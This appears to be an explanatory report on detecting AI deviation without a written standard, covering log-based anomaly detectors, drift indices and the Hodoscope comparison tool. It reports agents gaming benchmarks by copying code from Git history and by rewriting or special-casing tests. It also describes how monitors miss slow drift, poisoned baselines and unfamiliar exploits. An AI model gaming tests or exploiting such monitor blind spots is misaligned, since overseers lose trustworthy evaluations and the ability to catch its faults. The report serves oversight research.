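# Detecting when an AI system deviates from a standard that nobody has written down

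## What it means to detect deviation without stating the standard

Detecting deviation in an AI system means noticing that it has departed from what it ought to do. If someone has written that standard down, a program can check each action against it. But nobody has written a complete standard for much of the work that people now give to AI systems, and perhaps nobody could. Researchers have therefore built detectors that compare the system with something else, such as its own past behavior or a second system with the same job.

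Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little human involvement, pays a company's invoices. The company requires a manager's signature on any payment above $10,000. The agent has settled several thousand invoices with one payment each, but when an invoice for $18,000 arrives, it sends the supplier $9,000 at once and $9,000 two days later. No rule covers splitting payments. The payment log looks the same whether the agent split the payment for a sensible reason, because the goods came in two deliveries, or to avoid needing a signature.

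### Why the standard is missing

Often people know the standard but have never written it down. An experienced bookkeeper who saw the two payments would ask about the deliveries and then judge them. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want it to be reasonably quick and to break neither the mug nor anything else. They may build in a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Rudner and Toner call what the designers want the ideal specification, the formula the design specification, and the robot's actual behaviour the revealed specification. The design specification falls short of the ideal one partly because some goals are hard to put into equations, and partly because a system may meet situations that its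 designers did not foresee. Writing rules more carefully helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

In other cases a right answer exists, but the overseer cannot check it. Suppose the agent also works out what the company owes in tax across thirty countries. The company bought the agent because finding the correct figure by hand would take months, so an overseer who sees a strange total still does not know whether it is wrong.

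In other cases, people disagree about what the agent should do, or have never settled it. For example, the finance director and the head of purchasing may reasonably disagree about whether the agent should pay small suppliers early when cash is tight. There may then be no standard for the agent to deviate from, and arguments that behaviour alone cannot fix a norm are strongest in cases like this one.

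### Anomalies and deviations

The *standard* is what the system ought to do or value, whether or not anyone has stated it. A *specification* is an explicit statement of the standard, such as a rule, a scoring rubric or a list of forbidden acts. (Rudner and Toner use the word more broadly, and their "ideal specification" is what this report calls a standard.) A *reference* is whatever a detector compares the system with in place of a specification. An *anomaly* is a difference from the reference, which may or may not be bad. A *deviation* is a departure from the standard. The *overseer* is the person, team or tool responsible for noticing deviations and judging them.

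Measured against the agent's own record, the split payment is certainly an anomaly. Whether it is a deviation is still open. The two questions cut across each other:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The agent pays a correct invoice in one payment on the due date. | Every month the agent pays a fuel surcharge that the supplier's contract does not allow. |
| Unusual | The agent splits a payment because the goods came in two deliveries. | The agent splits a payment, and no manager gets to sign for it. |

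Comparing an act with the record determines its row in this table, but the overseer cares about its column. The comparison therefore raises a needless alarm over the two deliveries and misses the surcharge, because the agent has always paid it. The miss is probably the worse error, since a needless alarm at least gets somebody to look. A different reference might help. If agents at other companies refuse the same supplier's surcharge, this agent's payments will look unusual. But changing the reference only moves acts between rows and doesn't show which column they belong in.

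Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, points out that an improbable case is not necessarily an outlier, because the more possibilities there are, the smaller the probability of each. Nearly every invoice combines a supplier, a date and an amount that the agent has never processed together before. Somebody therefore has to choose which differences the detector should treat as unusual.

### Models, scores and AUROC

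Most of the systems here are large language models. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide from a US commission that reports to Congress on China, describes them as generating text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. What a model has learned is stored in its *parameters*, numerical values that training adjusts. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Because activations vary with the input while the parameters stay fixed, a detector can look in the activations for signs that the model is handling one invoice differently from the rest. *Fine-tuning* adapts an existing model to a narrower use by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a firm's own invoices, which changes the parameters.

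A detector usually gives each case a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and the overseer picks a threshold and examines the cases above it. A false positive is a harmless case above the threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of all harmless cases that are false positives.

Suppose a detector scores five payments. Two are bad, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are harmless, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two bad payments with a false positive rate of zero. Lowering it to 0.35 catches both but also flags one of the three harmless payments. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than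 chance and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. In this example, the bad payment's score is higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad and a harmless payment, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

AUROC does not reflect how rare bad cases are, so a detector with a high score can still overwhelm its overseer with false alarms. More importantly for this subject, computing an AUROC requires knowing which cases are bad. Whoever evaluates a detector therefore needs a standard, even if the detector itself runs without a stated one.

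### Forerunners in computer security and software testing

The idea predates language models. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a model for detecting intruders on computer systems, on the premise that somebody who exploits a system's weaknesses will use it abnormally. Her detector keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity, compares new log entries with the profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. If a clerk's account starts reading hundreds of files at three in the morning, the detector reports it, even though no rule forbids clerks to read files at night, and even if the clerk has only changed shifts.

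In a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs, Elaine Weyuker considered how to test programs whose answers nobody can check. Testing ordinarily requires an *oracle*, a way to tell whether an output is correct. Many programs have none, because people wrote them to find out something they did not know. One remedy she discussed is to have a second team independently write a program for the same task, and then to compare the outputs. If only one output can be right, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Both programs can still be wrong when they agree, since two teams can make the same mistake.

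*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) looked for errors in the source code of the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. Hundreds or thousands of developers had built up Linux's conventions with little coordination and had documented almost none of them. The paper used two methods that aimed to find "what is incorrect without knowing what is correct".

One way to detect an error without stating the standard is to look for a contradiction. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address; a null pointer holds none, and a program that reads through it can crash. A Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null and, if it was, printed an error message that read through the same pointer. The check is useful only if the pointer can be null, but printing the message is safe only if it is not. Anyone can see that something is wrong without knowing what the pointer should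 have been.

The other was deviation from common practice, which Engler and colleagues illustrate with a toy program. It has one lock and two variables, *a* and *b*. A lock lets only one part of a program at a time change whatever it guards, but code rarely records which lock guards which variable. The checker begins by assuming that the lock guards both, then counts how often the code behaves accordingly. The program uses *a* four times, three of them while holding the lock. It uses *b* three times, only once while holding it. The checker then ranks the apparent violations by

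z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of uses, e is the number that obey the supposed rule, and p₀ is the share of obedient uses to expect, which they typically set at 0.9. For *a* this gives (0.75 − 0.9)/0.15, or −1. For *b* it gives about −3.3. The single unguarded use of *a* therefore goes above the two unguarded uses of *b* on the list, and a person reads the list from the top until the false alarms become too many. Four uses are very thin evidence, of course. Had the code obeyed the supposed rule 999 times in 1,000, z would have been above 10, and the lone exception would almost certainly deserve a look.

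The approach worked well on real code. Three contradiction checkers for null pointers found 205 bugs in one version of Linux and raised 40 false alarms. These counts don't give a false positive rate, which would require counting all the harmless code that the checkers passed over. Engler and colleagues judged the reports themselves and concede that they could have been wrong because they were not Linux developers. They sent almost all the bugs to the people who maintained the code, and many led to immediate fixes. A puzzling false alarm also led them to a kind of error they had not thought of. When a certain routine failed, it returned an error code in the form of a memory address. One piece of code that used the routine checked for null instead, so after a failure it would have written to an invalid location in memory.

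People still supplied a good part of the standard. They wrote the templates, such as "*a* must be paired with *b*", and the checkers filled them in from the code. They also assumed that programmers want safe code and are usually right. The second assumption can fail, as it did when Engler and colleagues found a null-pointer mistake that somebody had pasted into twenty places. A contradiction check catches every copy because each one contradicts itself, but a check that counts common practice could easily have treated the twenty copies as a convention.

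### Onnes's objection

Onnes, a computer scientist at Utrecht, has turned this sort of worry into a general objection. Anomaly detection, as in the search for credit card fraud, represents normal behaviour with a model fitted to data. Such a model describes the process that produced the data. An overseer wants to compare the AI system with *intended* behaviour, but fitting a model to more data only yields a second model of the process that the AI system already models. Her example is a system that decides on loans. If the bank wants the decisions to be fair, it is unclear what fairness would entail, and the record of past loans may not show it. Onnes concludes that people must supply the expectations from outside, and that monitoring itself is "a technical operation devoid of assigning value".

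Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants and trained on the résumés of people it had hired before. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". A detector that used Amazon's past hiring as its reference would have found no deviation, because the tool was reproducing that hiring faithfully.

The objection seems right about what an anomaly means, but the Linux results are evidence that anomalies are still useful. Programmers mostly do what they intend, so unusual code is a fair clue that the code departs from what they intended. How closely an AI system's usual behavior matches the intended behavior is an empirical question, and the answer depends a great deal on what the detector uses as its reference.

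### What a detector can compare a system with

The simplest reference is the system's own past behaviour, or only the *trusted data* within it, which are examples where people believe the system behaved as intended. The invoice agent's illicit surcharge does not stand out against its whole record. It may stand out against payments that an accountant has vetted, but detecting it then depends partly on the accountant's judgement.

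A detector can instead compare the system with others. If three agents from different developers refuse the surcharge and this one pays it, the difference is plain. This comparison fails if all four learned the same bad habit from similar training data. A detector can also check whether the system contradicts itself. The agent may say that the contract does not allow a surcharge and then pay it. As with the null pointer, the answer and the payment cannot both be right, and the overseer can know this without having read the contract.

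The remaining two references require more access to the system. One is its usual internal activity. The agent's activations when it approves the surcharge may differ from those when it matches an ordinary invoice to an order, even though the payments look alike from outside. The other is an earlier version of the same model. If the agent began paying the surcharge only after its last fine-tuning, comparing the two versions can reveal the change, but a fault that predates the fine-tuning will appear in both.

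## Scoring behaviour against a record of normal behaviour

Companies that run AI agents usually log which tools the agent called in each run, the inputs it gave them and what they returned. A detector can fit a statistical model to past logs and flag new runs that don't match it well. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines this task as identifying departures from "normal or expected" behaviour, though logs show only what is normal, not what is expected.

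### From logs to a score

Someone first has to choose which runs count as normal. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. They wanted to detect silent failures, in which an agent stops before the job is done, reports no error and ends the conversation politely. As trusted data, they used only the 64 of their 660 runs that had left the customer database in the right state.

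Next, somebody turns each run into numbers, or *features*, and the choice matters a great deal. Naagarajan and Streif tried the length of the transcript. Failing airline agents tended to work longer before giving up, so length gave an AUROC of 0.74 there. Failing retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the same feature scored 0.46, a little worse than chance. They also measured how far the wording of a run lay from the wording of trusted runs. This reached 0.81 in one set of runs but 0.55 after they changed the model that played the customer, so the score depended partly on whom the agent was talking to. (A distance computed on the agent's activations held up better.)

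The detector then needs a model of normal. Suppose the invoice agent's trusted runs average 10 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 3, and 2 requests to outside services, with a standard deviation of 1. The two counts rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, because bigger jobs need more of both. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a run lies from the average while allowing for this:

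d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the run's features, μ holds their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. With only two features, it is easier to express each as a number of standard deviations from its average, z₁ and z₂. If ρ is the correlation, then

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

A run with 16 tool calls and 5 outside requests has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, so d² = (4 − 9.6 + 9)/0.36, or about 9.4, and the distance is about 3.1. A run with 16 tool calls and 1 outside request has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −1, so d² = (4 + 3.2 + 1)/0.36, or about 22.8, and the distance is about 4.8. Neither of the second run's counts is remarkable by itself, but a run of that length would normally make three or four outside requests. A detector that ignored the correlation would reverse the ranking, scoring the first run 3.6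 and the second 2.2. The run with the higher distance may still be the better one, perhaps because the agent found what it needed in the company's own files.

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the record forms a single cluster around one average. If half the agent's runs are routine invoices of 4 to 6 tool calls and half are disputes of 40 to 60, a run of 27 calls lies almost exactly at the average, although nothing in the record resembles it. The *local outlier factor* avoids this problem by comparing the density of runs around a given run with the density around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the densities are similar, and a much higher score means the run is more isolated than its neighbours. A run of 10 calls would score high because the routine invoices nearest to it differ from one another by at most two calls. A run of 65 calls probably would not, since disputes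 tend to differ by several calls anyway.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted the local outlier factor and two other standard detectors to clean agent runs. One was an *isolation forest*, which scores a case by how few random cuts through the data are needed to separate it from the rest. The other was a *one-class support vector machine*, which draws a boundary around the clean cases.

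The last step is to set the threshold. If the invoice agent's two features followed a bell-shaped distribution, about 1 trusted run in 110 would score above 3.1 and about 1 in 90,000 above 4.8. Real logs rarely fit that distribution so well, so Naagarajan and Streif took the threshold from the trusted runs' own scores. They chose what share of good runs they would accept flagging, 10% in their main results, and set the threshold at the score that this share exceeded. They scored each trusted run against a reference that excluded it, because a run that helps set the average looks closer to the average than it should. The detector uses no examples of failure. But 64 runs are too few to locate a threshold that only one good run in a thousand should exceed, and rare failures require thresholds at least that strict.

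### When bad runs are rare

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are bad. A detector catches 95% of the bad runs and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 bad runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its *precision*, the share of flags that are right, is below 1%. Catching all 100 bad runs would barely change this. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

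*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer networks. It assumes a small site that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten entries. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson took studies of power stations and factories to suggest that most operators would stop trusting a detector by the time half its alarms were false. All the anomaly detection results the paper compared had false positive rates at least ten times too high.

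Some detectors that searched for signatures of known attacks came close to the target, but signature detectors also caught far fewer attacks of new kinds. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on expert interviews about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, describes the same trade-off. The experts preferred anomaly detection for threats that nobody has seen yet, but the interviews also covered its mixed record in cybersecurity, where human-written signatures have historically worked better.

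Researchers who test detectors for AI agents rarely reproduce these conditions. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. One of the detectors they trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one. Naagarajan and Streif's detector had a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs failed and 0.06 when 1% did. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to rank runs for human review. This seems right, because an overseer with time to read fifty runs a day can start at the top of the list, as Engler and colleagues did with their suspected bugs, and the AUROC gives some indication of how well the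 list is ordered.

### Detectors for sequences of actions

Counts of tool calls don't record the order of an agent's actions. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on whole sequences of steps. The training data were 5,752 correct runs from two public collections, one of customer requests in fields such as banking and telecoms, the other of harmless software commands. The network turns the task description into a list of 128 numbers and the agent's steps into another. Training makes the two lists more similar when they belong to the same run and less similar when the steps come from a different task. The network also learns to reconstruct the steps from their list, which it should do poorly for sequences unlike those in the training data. Trajectory Guard can therefore flag a plan that does not suit the task, or steps in an unusual order.

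To test it, Advani had the language model GPT-5 damage 836 other correct runs by inserting one to three wrong steps, and mixed them with 1,000 intact runs. Trajectory Guard reached an *F1* score of 0.92, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and *recall*, the share of bad cases caught. An isolation forest scored 0.53 and a one-class support vector machine 0.55, probably because both used an average over all the steps, which one bad step barely changes. Four language models that judged the runs scored between 0.81 and 0.95. The best of them, Gemini Flash 1.5, did slightly better than Trajectory Guard but took nearly twenty times as long.

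Advani also reports that the detector caught 86% of 3,802 bad runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logged failures of multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained any good runs, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The more informative results, from the mixed test, imply that Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of the good runs. At that rate, the company's million runs would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

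Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained TrajAD, a language model with four billion parameters, to detect whether a run was anomalous and, if so, where it first went wrong. Their dataset had 63,484 runs, half normal and half anomalous, with a tenth kept for testing. They made the anomalous runs by changing one step of a correct run and having a strong language model carry on from the mistake. TrajAD's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs, was 0.82, against 0.70 for the same model without the extra training. It found the faulty step and gave a roughly matching description of it in 54% of cases, while every untrained model did so in under 10%. Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on a field they had left out of the training data, tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. It scored 0.83 on those tasks, against 0.71 for the untrained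 model.

### Whether these detectors do without a specification

Neither detector needs a description of a good run, but TrajAD does need a description of a bad one. Liu and colleagues define a run as anomalous if the agent fails at the task, takes more steps than necessary, or carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. In one of their examples, an agent repeats a cleaning action and TrajAD flags the repetition as inefficient. An overseer who wanted the cleaning done twice would disagree with that label. TrajAD is a classifier for a specification that Liu and colleagues gave partly in words and partly as 31,742 damaged runs.

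Trajectory Guard comes closer to doing without a specification, since the network learns only from correct runs. But Advani chose the threshold by testing it on runs that GPT-5 had damaged. GPT-5 was told to add steps that were "logically inconsistent with the sequence, in-domain, and syntactically plausible but semantically wrong". These instructions are also a specification, though a vague one, and GPT-5 had to fill in the rest. One of the damaged telecoms runs ends with a check for scheduled tower maintenance, which might well be useful to a customer. Advani acknowledges that the method risks circularity.

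Abbasi and colleagues' results are another reason to be cautious about manufactured examples. They trained five detectors on one synthetic collection of attacks and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, where the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. The detectors had apparently learned how the synthetic data was generated. For instance, attacked runs in that collection tended to have short tool outputs, and when Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the output that carried each attack, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test Trajectory Guard or TrajAD as released, but both relied on examples damaged by a language model and could have the same problem.

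Naagarajan and Streif's detector uses no damaged runs, but its trusted runs are those that left the database in the right state, and somebody had to define that state.

### Good but rare, bad but usual

Tests also produce false alarms like the one over the two deliveries. Trajectory Guard's precision drops on runs of more than ten steps, because 128 numbers are too few to rebuild a long sequence well, even a valid one. An agent that works through a difficult job is therefore more likely to be flagged for review than one that does an easy job quickly. Unfamiliar tools cause false alarms too. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more and more tools from a detector, and its false positive rate had risen from 19% to 66% by the time all the names were hidden. A company that gives its agent a new set of tools may therefore get many alarms about runs in which nothing is wrong.

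The opposite error is to miss bad behaviour that is already in the record, as with the fuel surcharge. Suppose that in 30% of past runs the invoice agent sent data to a service it should not have used. Those runs average 6 outside requests and the clean runs average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A run with 6 requests is 4 standard deviations above the average for clean runs. The whole record has an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the same run is only 1.3 standard deviations above that average and is not flagged.

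Contamination does not always do this much damage. Naagarajan and Streif report that the activation-based version of their detector remained useful when about 30% of its reference runs were unlabelled failures. The damage is probably worst when the bad runs all go wrong in the same way, as they do here. An attacker can also contaminate the record deliberately. Axelsson lists among the known problems of anomaly detection that an intruder may train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

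### Slow change and drift indices

An agent's work changes over time, so many detectors use a *rolling baseline*, recomputed from recent behaviour. Suppose an agent's daily average of outside requests starts at 2 and rises by 0.1 a day. The detector compares each day's average with the mean of the previous ten days and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 3.

| Day | Requests per run | Mean of previous ten days | Above rolling baseline | Above original level |
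|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.45 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 31 | 5.1 | 4.55 | 0.55 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 11.45 | 0.55 | 10.0 |

A baseline fixed at the original level would trigger an alarm on day 31, but the rolling baseline never does, because it rises as fast as the behaviour. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes this weakness in the statistical baselines of existing security tools, which catch abrupt changes well but may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists.

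*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) proposes an alarm for changes in a model's values, but the alarm has the same problem. A classifier sorts the model's replies into five kinds of behaviour, and "ethical entropy" measures how widely the replies spread across them. The alarm compares each reading with the one before and goes off only if they differ by more than 0.001. A steady rise of 0.0009 per reading would never set it off, even though about 650 such steps would take a model from 0.12, the average reported for models trained to behave well, to the 0.70 reported for models with less of that training. Entropy is also a strange measure of values, since a model that gave the same harmful kind of reply every time would score zero.

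Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, avoid the moving baseline. They had a language model improve its answers over as many as 20 rounds, and compared each answer with the first one rather than the previous one. Their Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four measurements:

| Component | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Distance between the two answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning | 0.38 |
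| Distributional | Distance between the spread of early embeddings and the spread of recent ones | 0.29 |
| Structural | Differences in length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Difference in how often each word or word piece occurs | 0.12 |

All four measures describe text, and none directly captures a goal or a value. Suppose a 20-word reply tells a clerk to pay a surcharge, and a later version changes only "pay" to "refuse". The lexical score is 0.05, which adds 0.006 to the index, and the structural score hardly moves. The embeddings may or may not reflect the reversal. But if the reply doubles in length while giving the same advice, the length part of the structural score reaches its maximum. Correcting a wrong answer also counts as drift, because the first answer is the reference even if it was wrong.

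Human judgement enters when the index is calibrated. Experts marked which answers had drifted substantially, and Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the alarm threshold to match those labels. They used only 18 tasks for this, so the fit can't be very secure. (The paper also gives the share of tasks on which the process settled down as both 27.5% and 91.5%, which is a reason to be careful with its other figures.)

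The main experiment covered 63 tasks each in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. On the truthfulness tasks, the index averaged 0.35, below the alarm threshold of 0.44, but the model broke the experiment's rules 170 times. In 91 of these cases, it made something up. Sahoo and colleagues counted the violations by checking the answers against a separate list of written constraints.

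## Comparing the actions of different groups of agents

An agent that has always paid an illicit fuel surcharge looks normal compared with its own record, but it may look odd beside agents from other developers. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) built a tool on this idea and used it mainly to find agents that cheat on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. They call the general approach *unsupervised monitoring*. The software picks out distinctive behaviour for people to review, without being given a list of kinds of misbehaviour in advance or judging whether an action is bad.

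Hodoscope is based on the assumption that misbehaviour is rarely spread evenly across runs. A strong model may cheat in ways that a weaker one never discovers, or a model may cheat on only one benchmark because only that one has a loophole. Hodoscope therefore measures how much more common an action is in one group of runs than in the others, regardless of how rare it is overall. A group might be all the runs of one model, or a model's runs on one kind of task.

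### From actions to a map

The tool splits every run into single actions, each consisting of a tool call and whatever the tool returned. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent reason. The model is instructed to leave out the names of files, libraries and projects, because otherwise actions might be grouped by project instead of by purpose. For example, it should summarise reading part of a file as "Read a range of lines from a source file".

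An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE reduces these to two, which gives a flat map on which similar actions mostly lie close together. The tool then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, by placing a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averaging the bumps. If f̂_g(p) is the estimate for group g at point p, and there are K groups, the density difference is

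Δ_g(p) = f̂_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{g′≠g} f̂_{g′}(p)

This is the group's own density minus the average density of the other groups.

Suppose three invoice agents, A, B and C, come from different developers. If each kind of action fills a region of the same size on the map, its share of an agent's actions can stand in for its density:

| Kind of action | A | B | C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
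| Match an invoice to an order | 60% | 62% | 64% | −3 |
| Write to a supplier | 26% | 34% | 33% | −7.5 |
| Pay a fuel surcharge | 12% | 2% | 1% | +10.5 |
| Cancel a duplicate payment | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |

A detector that looked for rare actions would rank cancelled duplicates first, even though all three agents cancel duplicates equally often. The density difference for those cancellations is zero. Surcharge payments are more common overall, but they stand out for agent A.

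A reviewer can look at the map, where red marks the regions in which the chosen group is over-represented, and click on points to read the actions. The tool also produces a ranked list. At each step it adds the action with the highest score:

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) · min_{j∈S} ‖x_i − x_j‖

Here x_i is the action's position on the map and S is the set of actions already on the list. The weight w is between 0.1 and 1 where the density difference is positive, and between 0 and 0.1 where it is negative. The first action listed is the one with the greatest weight. Suppose it is one of agent A's surcharge payments, with a weight of 1. A second surcharge payment, 0.1 away on the map, scores 0.1. A cancelled duplicate with a weight of only 0.1 scores 0.3 if it is 3 away, so it goes on the list next. The reviewer therefore sees several kinds of action early, instead of dozens of near-copies of the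 first.

### Three benchmarks

The Commit0 benchmark removes most of the code from a software project and has an agent write it again. The projects use Git, which stores earlier versions of the code, and the benchmark's designers had left that history in place, so an agent could list the earlier versions with `git log` and copy the original code. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on the benchmark before anyone had reported this flaw. They saw a cluster of Git-history commands that was unusually dense for one model, MiniMax-M2.5.

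The runs came from OpenHands, which publishes a ranking of models for software engineering. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports what happened after the repair, which was to give agents a copy of each project without its history:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
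| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half its score and took nearly four times as long, which is strong evidence that it had been copying. The other four models each lost about 12.5 points, and Neubig takes this as a sign that they had also used the history to some extent. That evidence is weaker because all the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a set of 16 tasks. Each of these models would then have lost only two tasks, and a repeat run might differ by that much anyway. Still, all four scores fell, and the blog post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) reports that Claude Opus had also copied from the history. The other models were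 therefore not a clean reference, but the comparison worked because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited the flaw much more than they did.

The other two tests were rediscoveries. In SWE-bench, agents fix real bugs, and ImpossibleBench alters such tasks so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on the original tasks with its actions on the impossible ones. Its actions on the impossible tasks formed separate clusters for rewriting tests, adding special cases to the code to satisfy a test, and storing hidden variables for the same purpose. Two of the three researchers had helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they had a good idea of what to expect.

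Zhong and colleagues compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others on SWE-bench. The team that first evaluated iQuest had used outdated software that left future bug fixes visible in the Git history. Only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions involved `git log`, but they formed an obvious cluster on the map. Zhong and colleagues say that each of their three investigations took less than ten minutes and required inspecting at most 12 actions.

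### How much reading the comparison saves

They also measured how far down the list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. The figures below are averages over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions, with standard deviations where the paper gives them.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
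| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| No summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN outlier detection | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

Confirmed cases made up 17.3% of the suspect group's actions on Commit0 (roughly one in 6), 1.1% on ImpossibleBench (roughly one in 89) and 3.3% on SWE-bench (roughly one in 30). Checking the actions in random order finds cases at about these rates. The full method reaches the first case between 6 and 23 times sooner than random order.

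Comparing the groups makes a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. Without the comparison, the tool still favours the parts of the map where the suspect group's actions are dense, and this works almost as well on the other two benchmarks, probably because Git-history commands have nearly identical summaries and so form a tight clump. On ImpossibleBench, the researchers designed one group of tasks to be impossible to pass honestly, so a difference between the groups was almost certain. The results are therefore better evidence that the tool works than that its premise is correct.

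HDBSCAN is a standard method that sorts points into clusters. Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the other groups' actions, then ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. They chose its main setting separately for each benchmark by checking which gave the best result, which an overseer could not do in practice. It still did worse than the full method every time, and on SWE-bench it did worse than random order. HDBSCAN gives a one-off oddity the same priority as a habit. The density difference avoids this because it reflects both how dense actions are within their own group and how sparse they are elsewhere, and a bad habit produces actions that are both.

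These ranks count only actions from the group with the known problem. A reviewer who did not know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect might have to read the top-ranked action for each, but 15 actions is still very little to read.

### What counts as a confirmed case

To compute the ranks, Zhong and colleagues had to define misbehaviour. On ImpossibleBench, they counted an edit to a test file as a confirmed case. On the other two benchmarks, they counted the use of any command on a short list of those that read the Git history. These rules are specifications, and although the tool can draw the map without them, the claim that it saves effort depends on them.

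Zhong and colleagues point out that such rigid rules miss subtler cheating, so a reviewer might reach the first real case sooner than one would expect from the figures. The rules might also count harmless actions as cheating. On SWE-bench, they counted every use of `git log` or `git show`, which programmers often use for ordinary reasons. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) applies a stricter rule. A violation requires evidence that there was a concrete way round the test, that the agent knowingly chose to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that this affected the grade or was intended to. For Git commands, the paper also compares what the command returned with what the agent submitted. Under that rule, some of the confirmed cases on SWE-bench might turn out to be harmless.

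Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements independently. Neubig writes that tools like Hodoscope will become part of OpenHands' regular checks. In *AgentPProf*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite Hodoscope without rerunning it, but they similarly subtract one group from another. They compared 238 failed runs of web-browsing agents with 202 successful ones and found that 44.6% of the steps in failed runs were attempts to recover from trouble, against 12.0% in successful runs. This comparison used a standard from the start, because somebody had already judged which runs succeeded.

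### Judges that don't know what to look for

One alternative, having a language model read every run and report anything suspicious, can miss exploits that the model has not been told about. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's use of `git log` to retrieve the official fix for a bug. The model rated the action as harmless and labeled it "a routine investigation step". After they added a description of the exploit, it flagged the same action immediately.

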